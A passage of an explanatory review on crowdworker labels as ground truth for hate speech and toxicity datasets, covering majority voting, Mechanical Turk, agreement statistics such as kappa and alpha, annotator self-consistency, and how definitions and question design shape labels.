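# Crowdworker labels as ground truth for hate, offence and toxicity: annotator disagreement and expert adjudication

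## How crowd labels came to serve as ground truth

Hate speech detection means deciding automatically whether a text attacks people because of the group they belong to. Related systems detect offensive language or toxicity, a looser term for comments that spoil a conversation. Social media companies want such systems because they receive far more posts than their staff can read. Most systems researchers have built learn from examples. Somebody collects posts and labels each one as hateful or not, and a program then adjusts itself until its own answers resemble those labels. Researchers call them reference labels, or ground truth, and use them both to train the model and to test it on posts held back from training.

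In many of the largest datasets, the labels come from crowdworkers, whom researchers pay per small task through an online marketplace and who usually have no training in the subject. Several crowdworkers label each item, such as a post or comment, and the researchers store the label chosen by majority vote.

### From a post to a score

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) followed all the usual steps in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. The matching tweets came from 33,458 accounts. The team downloaded everything those accounts had posted, 85.4 million tweets, and randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed term.

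Suppose one of the 25,000 tweets read "That referee is a proper charlie", an invented example using a word that was on the list. Workers on CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small online tasks, would have labelled it as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The team gave them a short definition of hate speech, which covered expressions of hatred towards a targeted group and language meant to humiliate or insult its members. The team also told them to consider context, and warned that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. According to *HateCheck* (2020), a later set of tests for hate speech detectors, 92% of the tweets were labelled by three workers each, and the rest by four to nine.

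If two workers chose "offensive" for the referee tweet and one chose "neither", the stored label is "offensive". The team assigned no label to tweets without a majority, which left 24,802 labelled tweets.

Davidson and colleagues then trained a simple statistical classifier on the wording of the tweets and compared its answers with the stored labels. If it answered "neither" for the referee tweet, that counted as a mistake, although one worker in three had given the same answer. The overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90 out of a possible 1. Precision is the share of the model's positive calls that match the label, and recall is the share of labelled cases that the model finds. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61. The overall score was much higher because roughly three-quarters of the tweets were labelled "offensive", and the model classified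 those well.

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, explicitly used crowdworkers as the standard for judging a classifier. They gathered crowd labels for more than 100,000 comments from English Wikipedia and found that their classifier matched the combined judgment of three crowdworkers. They then ran it over 63 million comments to study who writes personal attacks.

### Why researchers turned to crowds

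Hate speech is rare, so finding examples takes a lot of labelling. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that fewer than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful, which means a random 10,000 would yield under 300. Filtering by keyword raises the prevalence, meaning the share of items that truly belong to the harmful class, but it excludes hate that contains none of the listed words. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found keyword filters in 73 of them. Other ways of raising prevalence also distort the sample. Rahman and colleagues point to a 2016 dataset by Waseem and Hovy in which 31% of tweets were labelled hateful, but a single user had written 96% of the racist ones.

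Even after filtering, the released version of the Davidson data contains only 1,430 tweets labeled "hate speech". Since each tweet received at least three judgments, the team paid for over 50 judgments for every tweet that ended up with that label.

Crowdsourcing made labelling affordable. Rahman and colleagues had three workers label each of 9,667 tweets for about $5,000, or roughly 17 cents per label. Amazon advertised its Mechanical Turk marketplace as a global workforce available at any hour, and described temporary staff as slow to hire, expensive and hard to scale up.

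Crowdsourcing also divides the reading of hateful or offensive material among more people. Rahman and colleagues warn that sustained exposure to such material may harm annotators' health, and complain that earlier work on datasets had largely ignored the problem. *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (Qian, Bethke and colleagues, 2019) used 926 Mechanical Turk workers. *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (2024) lists its data as about 56,000 posts from Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. With three workers per conversation, each worker handled roughly 180 posts on average. By contrast, the Gab Hate Corpus used 18 trained annotators, who produced 86,529 annotations, about 4,800 each.

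A 2025 survey of multi-label hate speech classification by Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues examined 28 datasets with English text. Half held between 5,000 and 15,000 items, and the largest, a collection of news-site comments, held 1.8 million. Crowdsourced datasets mostly had about three judgments per item, though Founta and colleagues collected five for each of 80,000 tweets in 2018.

Wang and colleagues found crowdsourcing in only 29 of their 135 datasets. In 47 others, every annotator labelled every item, which suits a small group that the researchers pick and train themselves. But the crowdsourced datasets include several of the largest, among them the 1.8 million comments, the Founta tweets and the Wikipedia comments.

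### Mechanical Turk

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005. According to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*, Amazon first built it to label product data on its own retail site. It is named after a supposed chess-playing machine that hid a human player, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called it "artificial artificial intelligence". Customers, known as "requesters", posted batches of small tasks that workers anywhere could take, often for a few cents each. The requesters then approved or rejected the results. Amazon promoted the service for labelling machine-learning data and moderating web content, and hate speech datasets needed both kinds of work.

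Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026 and permanently on 30 September 2026 (*Closure FAQs*, 2026). SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's tool for producing labelled training data, also stopped offering Mechanical Turk workers. The only reason Amazon gave was "an assessment". TechSpot (2026) reported that Mechanical Turk had been losing ground to newer competitors and to platforms that use AI. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cited a 2023 study in which up to 46% of workers were already using AI to do the tasks.

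Datasets labelled by the marketplace's workers remain in use, including HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, but researchers can no longer send the same posts back there to see whether the labels come out the same. New labelling work goes to other marketplaces such as Prolific, which the organisers of a 2023 competition on detecting sexism used, and to specialist vendors such as Appen, which absorbed Figure Eight, formerly CrowdFlower. Some of it goes to language models. As early as 2022, Hartvigsen and colleagues released 274,000 statements about social groups that GPT-3 had written, with the intended label built into the prompt.

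### How common the majority vote is

Wang and colleagues recorded how the makers of each of their 135 datasets dealt with disagreement. Some datasets fall under more than one heading.

| What the makers did with disagreement | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Took a majority vote | 48 |
| Brought in additional annotators | 27 |
| Discarded the disputed items | 9 |
| Held a meeting to settle them | 8 |
| Used another method | 12 |
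| Did not report a method | 31 |
| Had no need of one | 16 |

Without the last two rows, majority voting accounts for a little over half of the remaining 88 datasets. It is close to universal among crowdsourced datasets. Of the 22 datasets tabulated in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023), seven were crowdsourced, and six of those used a majority vote.

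The main alternative is adjudication, in which someone with authority over the definition decides the disputed items. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, observe that large datasets mostly rely on majority votes, while smaller ones sometimes use an "expert", often one of the study's own authors. They cite Waseem and Hovy's dataset as an example. Wang and colleagues do not count author adjudication separately, so its frequency is unclear, but many cases are probably among the 27 datasets with additional annotators. Researchers' judgment also affects crowdsourced labels. Some teams have experts fix the answers to a small set of items in advance, then discard the work of anyone who gets too many wrong.

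### What the labels are supposed to capture

Three invented posts show how hate speech, offensive language and toxicity differ. "Ruritanians are all thieves, and nobody should rent to them" is hate speech because it attacks people for their national origin. "This damn printer is crap" is offensive language in the sense of coarse wording, though it attacks nobody. "Nobody here cares what you think, so stop posting" contains no swear word and mentions no group, but it is toxic in the sense of being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) traces this definition to the Wikipedia comment datasets.

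Dataset makers do not keep to these boundaries. In 2019, Zampieri and colleagues told their annotators to mark any profanity as offensive, so the printer post would count. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (2024) reproduces those instructions. *Beyond Toxic* (2023) describes another dataset, for which annotators picked out comments they personally found toxic, and swearing alone was not enough. The guidelines in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) group toxic and abusive words under "offensive", and even include abbreviations such as "lmao".

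Researchers differ on what counts as hate speech. Qian and colleagues showed their workers Facebook's definition, which describes it as a direct attack on people over a protected characteristic such as race, religion or disability. Political allegiance is not on that list, yet one of Rahman and colleagues' examples of hate speech is a joke about Republicans who control every branch of government and still get nothing done.

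*A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) counted 47 different labels across 69 datasets. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (2020), Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner compared the categories of several public datasets. According to Bhandari's summary, they found that dataset creators defined similar concepts differently, which made many of the datasets incompatible. The label "hateful" may therefore mean different things in different datasets, even when the annotators worked carefully.

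### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. It is separate from validity, which is how well the label captures the concept it is named after.

If three workers save time by marking every tweet that contains a slur as hate speech, they will always agree with one another, so their labels will be highly reliable. But they will mislabel every tweet that quotes a slur to condemn it. Davidson and colleagues found a similar error in their own data, where most workers had labelled a tweet protesting against the racist name of an American football team as "hate speech". They suspected that workers had skimmed for offensive words. Collecting more votes would not help if the additional workers skimmed in the same way.

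Annotators may also all understand the concept well and still disagree, because they draw its boundary in slightly different places. Any single answer on a borderline post is then unreliable, since it depends on whom the researcher happens to ask. Taken together, their answers may still track the concept better than the unanimous answers of annotators who just look for slurs. If answers vary at random, however, a single stored label is right only by luck.

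Labelling photographs of cats raises fewer of these difficulties. If three people disagree about whether a blurred animal is a cat or a small dog, at least one of them is wrong, and the majority vote is a sensible guess at the right answer, which somebody could check by asking the owner. With the post about Ruritanians, a researcher could find out who wrote it, to whom, and whether it was a joke. That might clear up a misreading, but someone would still have to decide whether such a post counts as hate speech, and more facts would not settle that. Prabhakaran and colleagues object to majority labels because the method assumes that one correct label always exists, which they doubt for a task like this.

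A written rule can provide a standard for judging whether a label is correct. If a platform's policy defines hate speech as an attack on a listed group, an annotator who applies the label to a post about a printer has misread the policy, and it is fair to call that an error. Bhandari adopts a distinction from Paul Röttger and colleagues between prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one written rule regardless of their own views, and descriptive annotation, in which they give their own views so that the range is recorded. Wang and colleagues consider a single label appropriate for prescriptive annotation but counterproductive for descriptive annotation.

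The reply holds only where the definition determines the label. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 23 had no reported definition. Davidson and colleagues provided one, but it left each worker to judge what counts as hatred or as an insult to a group, so workers often disagreed about hate speech. A majority chose "hate speech" for 5% of the tweets, but the choice was unanimous for only 1.3%, about a quarter of those. A majority chose "offensive" for 76%, and the choice was unanimous for 53%, about seven in ten of those.

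## Measuring how far annotators agree

The share of unanimous labels is a crude measure of agreement because it falls as more people label each item. Most researchers instead report a statistic that compares annotators in pairs, and the result depends heavily on which statistic they choose. Bäumler and colleagues' survey lists 92% agreement for Davidson and colleagues' tweets, a figure that CrowdFlower supplied, even though few of the "hate speech" labels were unanimous.

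### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben both label two batches of 100 posts. Hateful posts are rare in batch A and common in batch B.

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "hateful" | 5 | 45 |
| Only Ana says "hateful" | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ben says "hateful" | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "not hateful" | 85 | 45 |
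| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Some of this agreement would arise even if neither of them read the posts. In batch A, each used the label "hateful" for 10 posts in 100. If they had handed out labels at random at those rates, both would have said "hateful" on 1% of posts (0.10 × 0.10) and "not hateful" on 81% (0.90 × 0.90), so they would have agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved:

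kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For batch A that gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In batch B each annotator labelled half the posts "hateful", so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

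### Why rare labels lower kappa

Ana and Ben disagreed on ten posts in each batch, but kappa is much lower for batch A. Artstein and Poesio (2008) defend the lower score in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. They show that when a label is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of one annotator's uses of that label that the other annotator matched. Ben agreed with five of Ana's ten hateful labels in batch A and 45 of her 50 in batch B, so anyone who wants the labels in order to find hate speech has good reason to trust batch B more.

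Other researchers treat the drop as a defect, known as the kappa paradox, and correct for it. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give in India, uses prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). With *k* possible labels, PABAK is (*k* × observed agreement − 1) / (*k* − 1). For two labels this is twice the observed agreement minus one, so both of Ana and Ben's batches score 0.80. The adjustment can make a dataset's labels look much more reliable. For the Gab Hate Corpus, Bäumler and colleagues list a kappa of 0.23 and a PABAK of 0.67 for assaults on human dignity, and a kappa of 0.28 and a PABAK of 0.97 for calls to violence.

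For hate speech, unadjusted kappa is more useful than PABAK. Two annotators who each mark a random 5% of posts as hateful will agree on 90.5% of them. Their kappa is correctly 0, but their PABAK is 0.81. PABAK also rises if researchers add labels that nobody uses. With raw agreement of 90%, it is 0.80 for two labels and 0.875 for five. Artstein and Poesio make the same objection to S, an older coefficient with the same formula. PABAK is easier to justify in *RupeeBias*, where annotators checked translations and found nearly all of them acceptable.

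Hate speech is much rarer in everyday social media than in batch A. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues drew tweets at random from a single day on Twitter for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) and found that 0.29% were hateful, on average across eight languages. Two people who each labelled 0.29% of tweets as hateful at random would agree 99.4% of the time.

In the same project, rarity alone does not explain every low kappa. Annotators also marked scams and adult content, and raw agreement exceeded 97% for both. Across the eight languages, kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low figure to scams being both rare and harder to label consistently. Kappa alone does not measure how much each cause contributed.

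### More than two annotators

Cohen's kappa applies to two annotators who labelled the same items. Fleiss' kappa, published in 1971, extends it to any fixed number of labels per item. If two of three annotators call a post hateful and the other does not, one of the three pairs agrees, and the post scores one-third. Observed agreement is the average of these scores over all posts. Chance agreement is based on each label's share of all the labels given, regardless of which annotator gave them. The formula is otherwise the same as Cohen's.

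Crowdsourced data is often less regular, with three labels for one post and five for the next. Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from the systematic analysis of texts in the social sciences, can handle such gaps. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In batch A, Ana and Ben disagreed on 10% of the posts. Their 200 labels included 20 that were "hateful". Two labels drawn at random from those 200 would differ 18.1% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

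Alpha can also give some disagreements more weight than others. If the labels are "hate speech", "offensive" and "neither", a researcher might count a disagreement between "hate speech" and "offensive" as half a disagreement. Artstein and Poesio consider this useful, but warn that different weights give different values of alpha for the same labels, which makes the result harder to interpret.

Unlike alpha and Fleiss' kappa, Cohen's kappa also calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own rate of using a label, so disagreement between a strict annotator and a lenient one counts less heavily. Artstein and Poesio prefer alpha and Fleiss' kappa for measuring reliability, because labels are hard to reproduce if they depend on who happened to be strict.

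In practice, the choice between kappa and alpha rarely matters much. For example, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, asked six crowdworkers to find hostility towards immigrants in comments on German political parties' TikTok accounts. In the main round, the strictest crowdworker labelled 37% of comments hostile and the most lenient 16%. Despite this gap, the two coefficients were almost equal, with an average Cohen's kappa between pairs of 0.44 and an alpha of 0.43.

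### Published values

The table below gives agreement figures from recent work on hate speech, offensive language and toxicity. It adds several studies to those already mentioned. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) is a toxicity dataset, and *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) reports agreement on a sample of 500 tweets. In *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) gave 50 comments to two pools of people who had labelled subjective material professionally. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had crowdworkers label the same items twice, but the figure in the table is for agreement between different people.

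| Source | Annotators | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* | More than two | Offensive or not | Fleiss' kappa 0.81 |
| *Something Just Like TRuST* | Six trained students | Toxicity | Alpha 0.56 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Three trained native speakers per tweet | Hate, offensive or neutral, under Twitter's policy | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
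| Hakimi and colleagues, pilot | Six crowdworkers | Hostile to immigrants or not | Alpha 0.49 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, main round | Three of the six per comment | Hostile to immigrants or not | Alpha 0.43 |
| Dutta and colleagues, one year's experience | Four professionals | Toxicity | Alpha 0.40 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 22 crowdworkers | Hateful or not, in their own judgment | Fleiss' kappa 0.28 |
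| Dutta and colleagues, five or more years' experience | Six professionals | Toxicity | Alpha 0.27 |

Older crowdsourced datasets fall in a similar range. Bäumler and colleagues list an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain and 0.45 for personal attacks in the Wikipedia comments, but only 0.15 for the English part of a 2019 Twitter dataset. They list 0.93 for *HateCheck*, whose makers wrote its posts to be clear-cut. Seven of the 28 datasets they list have no agreement figure. One of these had a single annotator, and another includes only items on which its two annotators agreed.

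Agreement depends on the posts and the people labelling them, so the table is not a ranking of how carefully each team worked. Tonneau and colleagues used the same written rules throughout, but with different posts and annotators, kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. It was 0.42 for their general sample of English tweets and 0.64 for their sample from the United States.

Teams also influence the agreement figure by choosing whose labels to count. After a qualifying test, Hakimi and colleagues excluded one crowdworker who had passed the attention checks, because that person seldom agreed with the others about whether a comment was hostile. The crowdworker may have misunderstood the task, or understood it and taken a different view. In either case, the exclusion probably raised the measured agreement.

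### Why a single cut-off misleads

Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level of agreement as "little more than a black art". Researchers often use a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which calls agreement "fair" from 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Krippendorff's guidance is much stricter. In 1980 he suggested 0.8 for good reliability, with values from 0.67 upwards allowing tentative conclusions, and by 2004 he considered even 0.8 a low standard. Tonneau and colleagues' 0.50 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's guidance.

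Prevalence affects whether a batch meets any fixed threshold. A team that required a kappa of 0.67 would reject Ana and Ben's batch A and accept batch B, although raw agreement was the same. The team could also raise its kappa by adding more hateful posts to the sample, even if no annotator became better at recognising them.

An overall figure can also average together easy and difficult material, a problem that Artstein discusses in a chapter on agreement. Hakimi and colleagues broke their results down by topic. Pairs of crowdworkers gave the same label 95% of the time on 108 comments that rallied support for the far-right AfD party, but only 56% of the time on 16 comments about violent crime. Alpha was 0.50 for the first group and 0.08 for the second, so the overall figure of 0.46 does not show how little the crowdworkers agreed about violent crime. With so few comments, the values for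 single topics are also unstable. On 12 comments that expressed rejection, for example, raw agreement was 92% and alpha was −0.03.

How much agreement a project needs also depends on what the labels are for. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned from very noisy labels, as long as the disagreements followed no pattern the model could learn. When the disagreements did follow a pattern, even fairly consistent labels caused problems. On that evidence, an agreement coefficient is a poor guide to whether a model can learn from a dataset. Artstein and Poesio still want a minimum level of agreement, because a model may learn a meaningless pattern.

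*Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a comparison, in which a second group labels the same items and the researcher compares agreement between the groups with agreement inside each. Dutta and colleagues applied this method to toxicity ratings of online comments. Agreement was 0.24 within a control group, 0.27 within a group of LGBTQ annotators, and 0.21 between the two. All three values are low by any conventional scale, and people disagreed nearly as much with members of their own group as with members of the other.

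### When annotators disagree with themselves

The same person may label the same post differently on another day, which limits how far different people can agree. Few teams measure this inconsistency. Abercrombie and colleagues recruited 30 people through Prolific who spoke German as their first language and English fluently. Each labelled 96 short texts as hateful or not hateful, half in English and half in German. The team gave them a brief definition and one example of each label, and otherwise left them to use their judgment.

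At least two weeks later, the team invited the same people to label the same 96 texts again. Half the texts appeared in the same language as before and half in the other, to test whether a foreign language changes moral judgments. Both rounds also contained four unmistakably hateful posts to check attention. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds, 22 labelled all the check posts correctly, and the main results cover those 22.

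| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, all texts | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Same person, text in the same language | 72.3% | 0.44 |
| Same person, text in the other language | 76.9% | 0.53 |
| Different people | 64.2% | 0.28 |

On average, people changed their answer on about one text in four. Switching languages did not make them less consistent overall. Individuals' agreement with their own earlier answers ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. With only two possible answers, 20% is far worse than guessing. The researchers had shuffled the order of the answer options, so that person may have mixed them up in one round. Without that person, average agreement would be about 77%.

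These figures suggest that much of the disagreement between annotators came from each annotator's own inconsistency. Suppose Ana would call a post hateful on 80% of days and Ben on 40%. If they answer independently each time, Ana will contradict herself 32% of the time and Ben 48%, an average of 40%, but they will disagree with each other 56% of the time. The extra 16 percentage points come from the lasting difference between them, and equal the square of the gap between 0.8 and 0.4.

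In the study, people disagreed with themselves on 25.5% of texts and with one another on 35.8%. Under the same assumptions, roughly 70% of the disagreement between people came from inconsistency and the rest from lasting differences. This estimate is rough because people who remembered an earlier answer would look more consistent than they were, while a genuine change of mind would make them look less consistent.

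By the same reasoning, annotators cannot on average agree with one another more than they agree with themselves. A team that required a kappa of 0.8 from these annotators would be asking for far more agreement between them than each showed with their own earlier answers. Combining their votes made the labels much more stable. The majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of texts, with a kappa of 0.77, although that majority drew on 22 people rather than the usual three.

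Self-agreement can be high in this kind of work. Abercrombie and colleagues know of one comparable figure, a kappa of 0.89 for abusive language in conversations with chatbots, which experts labelled under closer supervision. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports results closer to Abercrombie and colleagues' own, though for a different task, identifying techniques of social influence in texts. Its annotators labelled some texts both before and after the main task. Average alpha was 0.44 between a person's two sets of labels and about 0.32 between people. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since the annotators had gained practice in between.

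### What the coefficients cannot show

Annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as when workers all mark every slur as hate speech. The texts in the self-agreement study already had labels from an earlier project, in which two annotators had reported almost perfect agreement. The majority vote of the 22 crowdworkers matched those labels on only 71.7% of texts, with a kappa of 0.44. Translation explains little of the gap, since the match was only 74.0% for the English versions. It is hard to say which set of labels is better, but the original pair's near-perfect agreement did not mean that other people would choose the same labels.

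A low value is just as hard to interpret. Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.44 could mean that Ben was tired and clicked at random on some posts, that the written rule didn't specify whether mocking a nationality counts as hate, or that both read every post closely but disagreed about what counts as hate. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers should keep this last kind of disagreement because it carries information about the text and its readers. To do so, they would need to separate it from random clicking, and kappa doesn't distinguish the two.

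Comparing each annotator's labels by topic can help distinguish careless labelling from a different view of hostility. The strictest of Hakimi and colleagues' crowdworkers labelled 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile, while the other five labelled between 18% and 33%. On comments that rallied support for the AfD, this person's rate was similar to the others'. The pattern probably reflects a particular view of what counts as hostility, since random clicking would not produce it.

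Having annotators label the same items twice can also help explain why they disagree. If they repeat their own answers on a post but differ from one another, they probably hold different views about it. If they also contradict themselves, the post may be ambiguous or difficult. Abercrombie and colleagues found both patterns among their 96 texts, but none of the features they tested as predictors of which texts caused problems, such as length, quotation or offensive words, had a strong effect.

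## Disagreement that comes from definitions, instructions and missing context

Researchers cause some of the disagreement, because they choose the question, the definition and how much of a conversation the annotators see. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) used German tweets about refugees to test whether giving annotators a definition helps them decide what counts as hate speech.

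Six members of the team had first labelled 541 such tweets, two people to a tweet. They all knew the published definitions of hate speech, but alpha was only 0.38. The team then showed 20 tweets to 56 internet users, randomly assigning them to two versions of a survey. In one, 25 people saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition. Everyone judged whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was from 1 to 6.

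Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the three questions and two groups, and reading the definition did not consistently raise it. However, people who had read the definition would have banned 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group. The definition was a rule that banned the content it described, which helps explain why those who read it gave the same answer to the hate speech question and the ban question in all but 18 of 500 cases.

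The definition had less effect on what people called hate speech. The rates were 32.6% with the definition and 40.3% without, and the difference was not statistically significant. The share of people who called a tweet hate speech correlated strongly between the groups (0.895), so both largely agreed on which tweets were most hateful.

The wording of Twitter's rule may explain why it helped so little. The rule prohibited attacks and threats over characteristics such as ethnicity, national origin or religion. Ross and colleagues discuss the statement "the refugees will live off our money", which is an unfair generalisation. Someone applying the rule would still have to decide whether the statement amounts to an attack and whether refugees are covered. The experiment used only 20 tweets, so it could have missed a small improvement in agreement, but probably not a large one.

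### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

Detailed guidelines can have a much larger effect. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that dataset makers should decide in advance whether annotators will apply a set policy (prescriptive annotation) or give their own opinions (descriptive annotation). A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation, while a researcher studying how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive annotation.

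To show the difference, the team recruited 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All 60 labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' data as hateful or not. The team had picked tweets on which the original three workers had split two to one, half with a majority for "hate speech" and half without.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
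|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion, whatever others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One-sentence definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines; disregard your personal feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |

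Workers given the one-sentence definition (the control group) agreed no more than workers asked for their own opinion (the descriptive group). The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, which suggests that workers with little guidance fell back on their own views. The prescriptive group received both the guidelines and a reminder to set personal feelings aside, so the guidelines may not be the only reason for its higher kappa. However, it seems unlikely that the reminder alone raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78.

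Kappa rose because the workers with guidelines agreed far more often about individual posts. Prevalence does not explain the gap here, although it did for Ana and Ben's two batches, because the less common label made up between 17% and 21% of the answers in all three groups. These shares can be calculated from raw agreement and kappa, which together determine the agreement expected by chance and therefore how often a group used each label.

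Agreement among annotators makes the labels reliable, but the labels are only as valid as the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose which belief to write into the guidelines, and that this choice may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. They also accept that no guidelines cover every post. Even with 300 pages of rules, like those Facebook's moderators used, annotators must sometimes use their own judgment.

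### How to read a low agreement value

A kappa of 0.20 means different things depending on the instructions. If annotators were told to apply a written rule, a low value suggests that they misapplied it or that it did not settle the disputed posts. Researchers can review those posts, correct the mistakes and clarify the rule. If annotators were told to give their own opinions, a low value may only show that opinions differ. Röttger and colleagues argue that in this case kappa measures, at best, how subjective the task is, not the quality of the dataset. But careless answers also lower kappa, and they are harder to identify without a rule to check them against.

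Tonneau and colleagues' annotators were applying Twitter's policy, so their agreement score of 0.50 points to a practical problem. Abercrombie and colleagues' lower score of 0.28 may partly reflect differences of opinion.

For some datasets it is unclear which interpretation applies. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and could not clearly place Davidson and colleagues' dataset or Waseem and Hovy's under either approach. Davidson and colleagues' definition depended partly on the worker's judgement of the poster's intent. Waseem and Hovy gave annotators 11 criteria, including whether a tweet "uses a problematic hashtag". Annotators who disagree about whether a hashtag is problematic have not necessarily misread the instructions, which provide no way to settle the question.

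### Splitting one question into two

Researchers can also change the question while keeping the same guidelines, as Hakimi and colleagues did in their work on German TikTok comments. In an early trial, they gave ten crowdworkers written guidelines and asked only whether each comment was anti-immigrant, yes or no. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.175. When the team reviewed the answers, the workers seemed to have been inconsistent in separating criticism of immigration policy from hostility towards immigrants.

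The team kept the guidelines but replaced the single question with two. The first asks whether the comment refers to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy. The second asks whether it portrays these groups negatively, for example through stereotypes, calls for deportation or blame for social problems. A comment counts as anti-immigrant only if both answers are yes. In the next pilot, with six crowdworkers and 200 comments, alpha was 0.49.

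The new wording probably helped, but the two figures do not show by how much. They are different statistics and, more importantly, come from different people and comments. The team recruited new crowdworkers for the second version, and excluding one who seldom agreed with the rest may account for some of the improvement.

The redesign also showed that the remaining disagreement was mostly about whether a comment was negative. In the pilot, alpha was 0.57 for the first question and 0.49 for the second, compared with 0.59 and 0.43 in the main round. In both rounds, alpha for the final label was almost identical to alpha for the second question, which asked about negativity. In one case, all six crowdworkers agreed that a comment saying the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians referred to immigrants, but they split four to two on whether it portrayed them negatively. The comment could be a description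 of the party's position or a way of calling Ukrainians criminals.

Splitting a question can also change how many items receive the harmful label. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used a short code of conduct that prohibited three features in comments on an imaginary online forum. Some Mechanical Turk workers read the code and judged whether each of 2,000 comments violated it. Others marked which of the three features each comment had, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a comment as a violation if it had at least one. More comments were counted as violations when workers marked features, by an average of less than eight percentage points. The same happened with rules about clothing, school meals and dogs. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging whether someone broke a rule.

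In the TikTok study, splitting the question seems to have had the opposite effect, at least for a language model. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of about 26,000 comments as anti-immigrant when Hakimi and colleagues asked a single question, but 21.8% when they asked two. One likely reason is that a TikTok comment needed two yeses to be labelled anti-immigrant, whereas one yes out of three was enough to violate the forum's code. Researchers who split a question should therefore check the labels against direct answers to the original question, even if agreement has improved.

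### The layout of the screen

The arrangement of the questions also affects the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) collected new labels for 3,000 of Davidson and colleagues' tweets from 917 crowdworkers in the United States. All the workers read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five question layouts. Three workers labelled each tweet in each layout.

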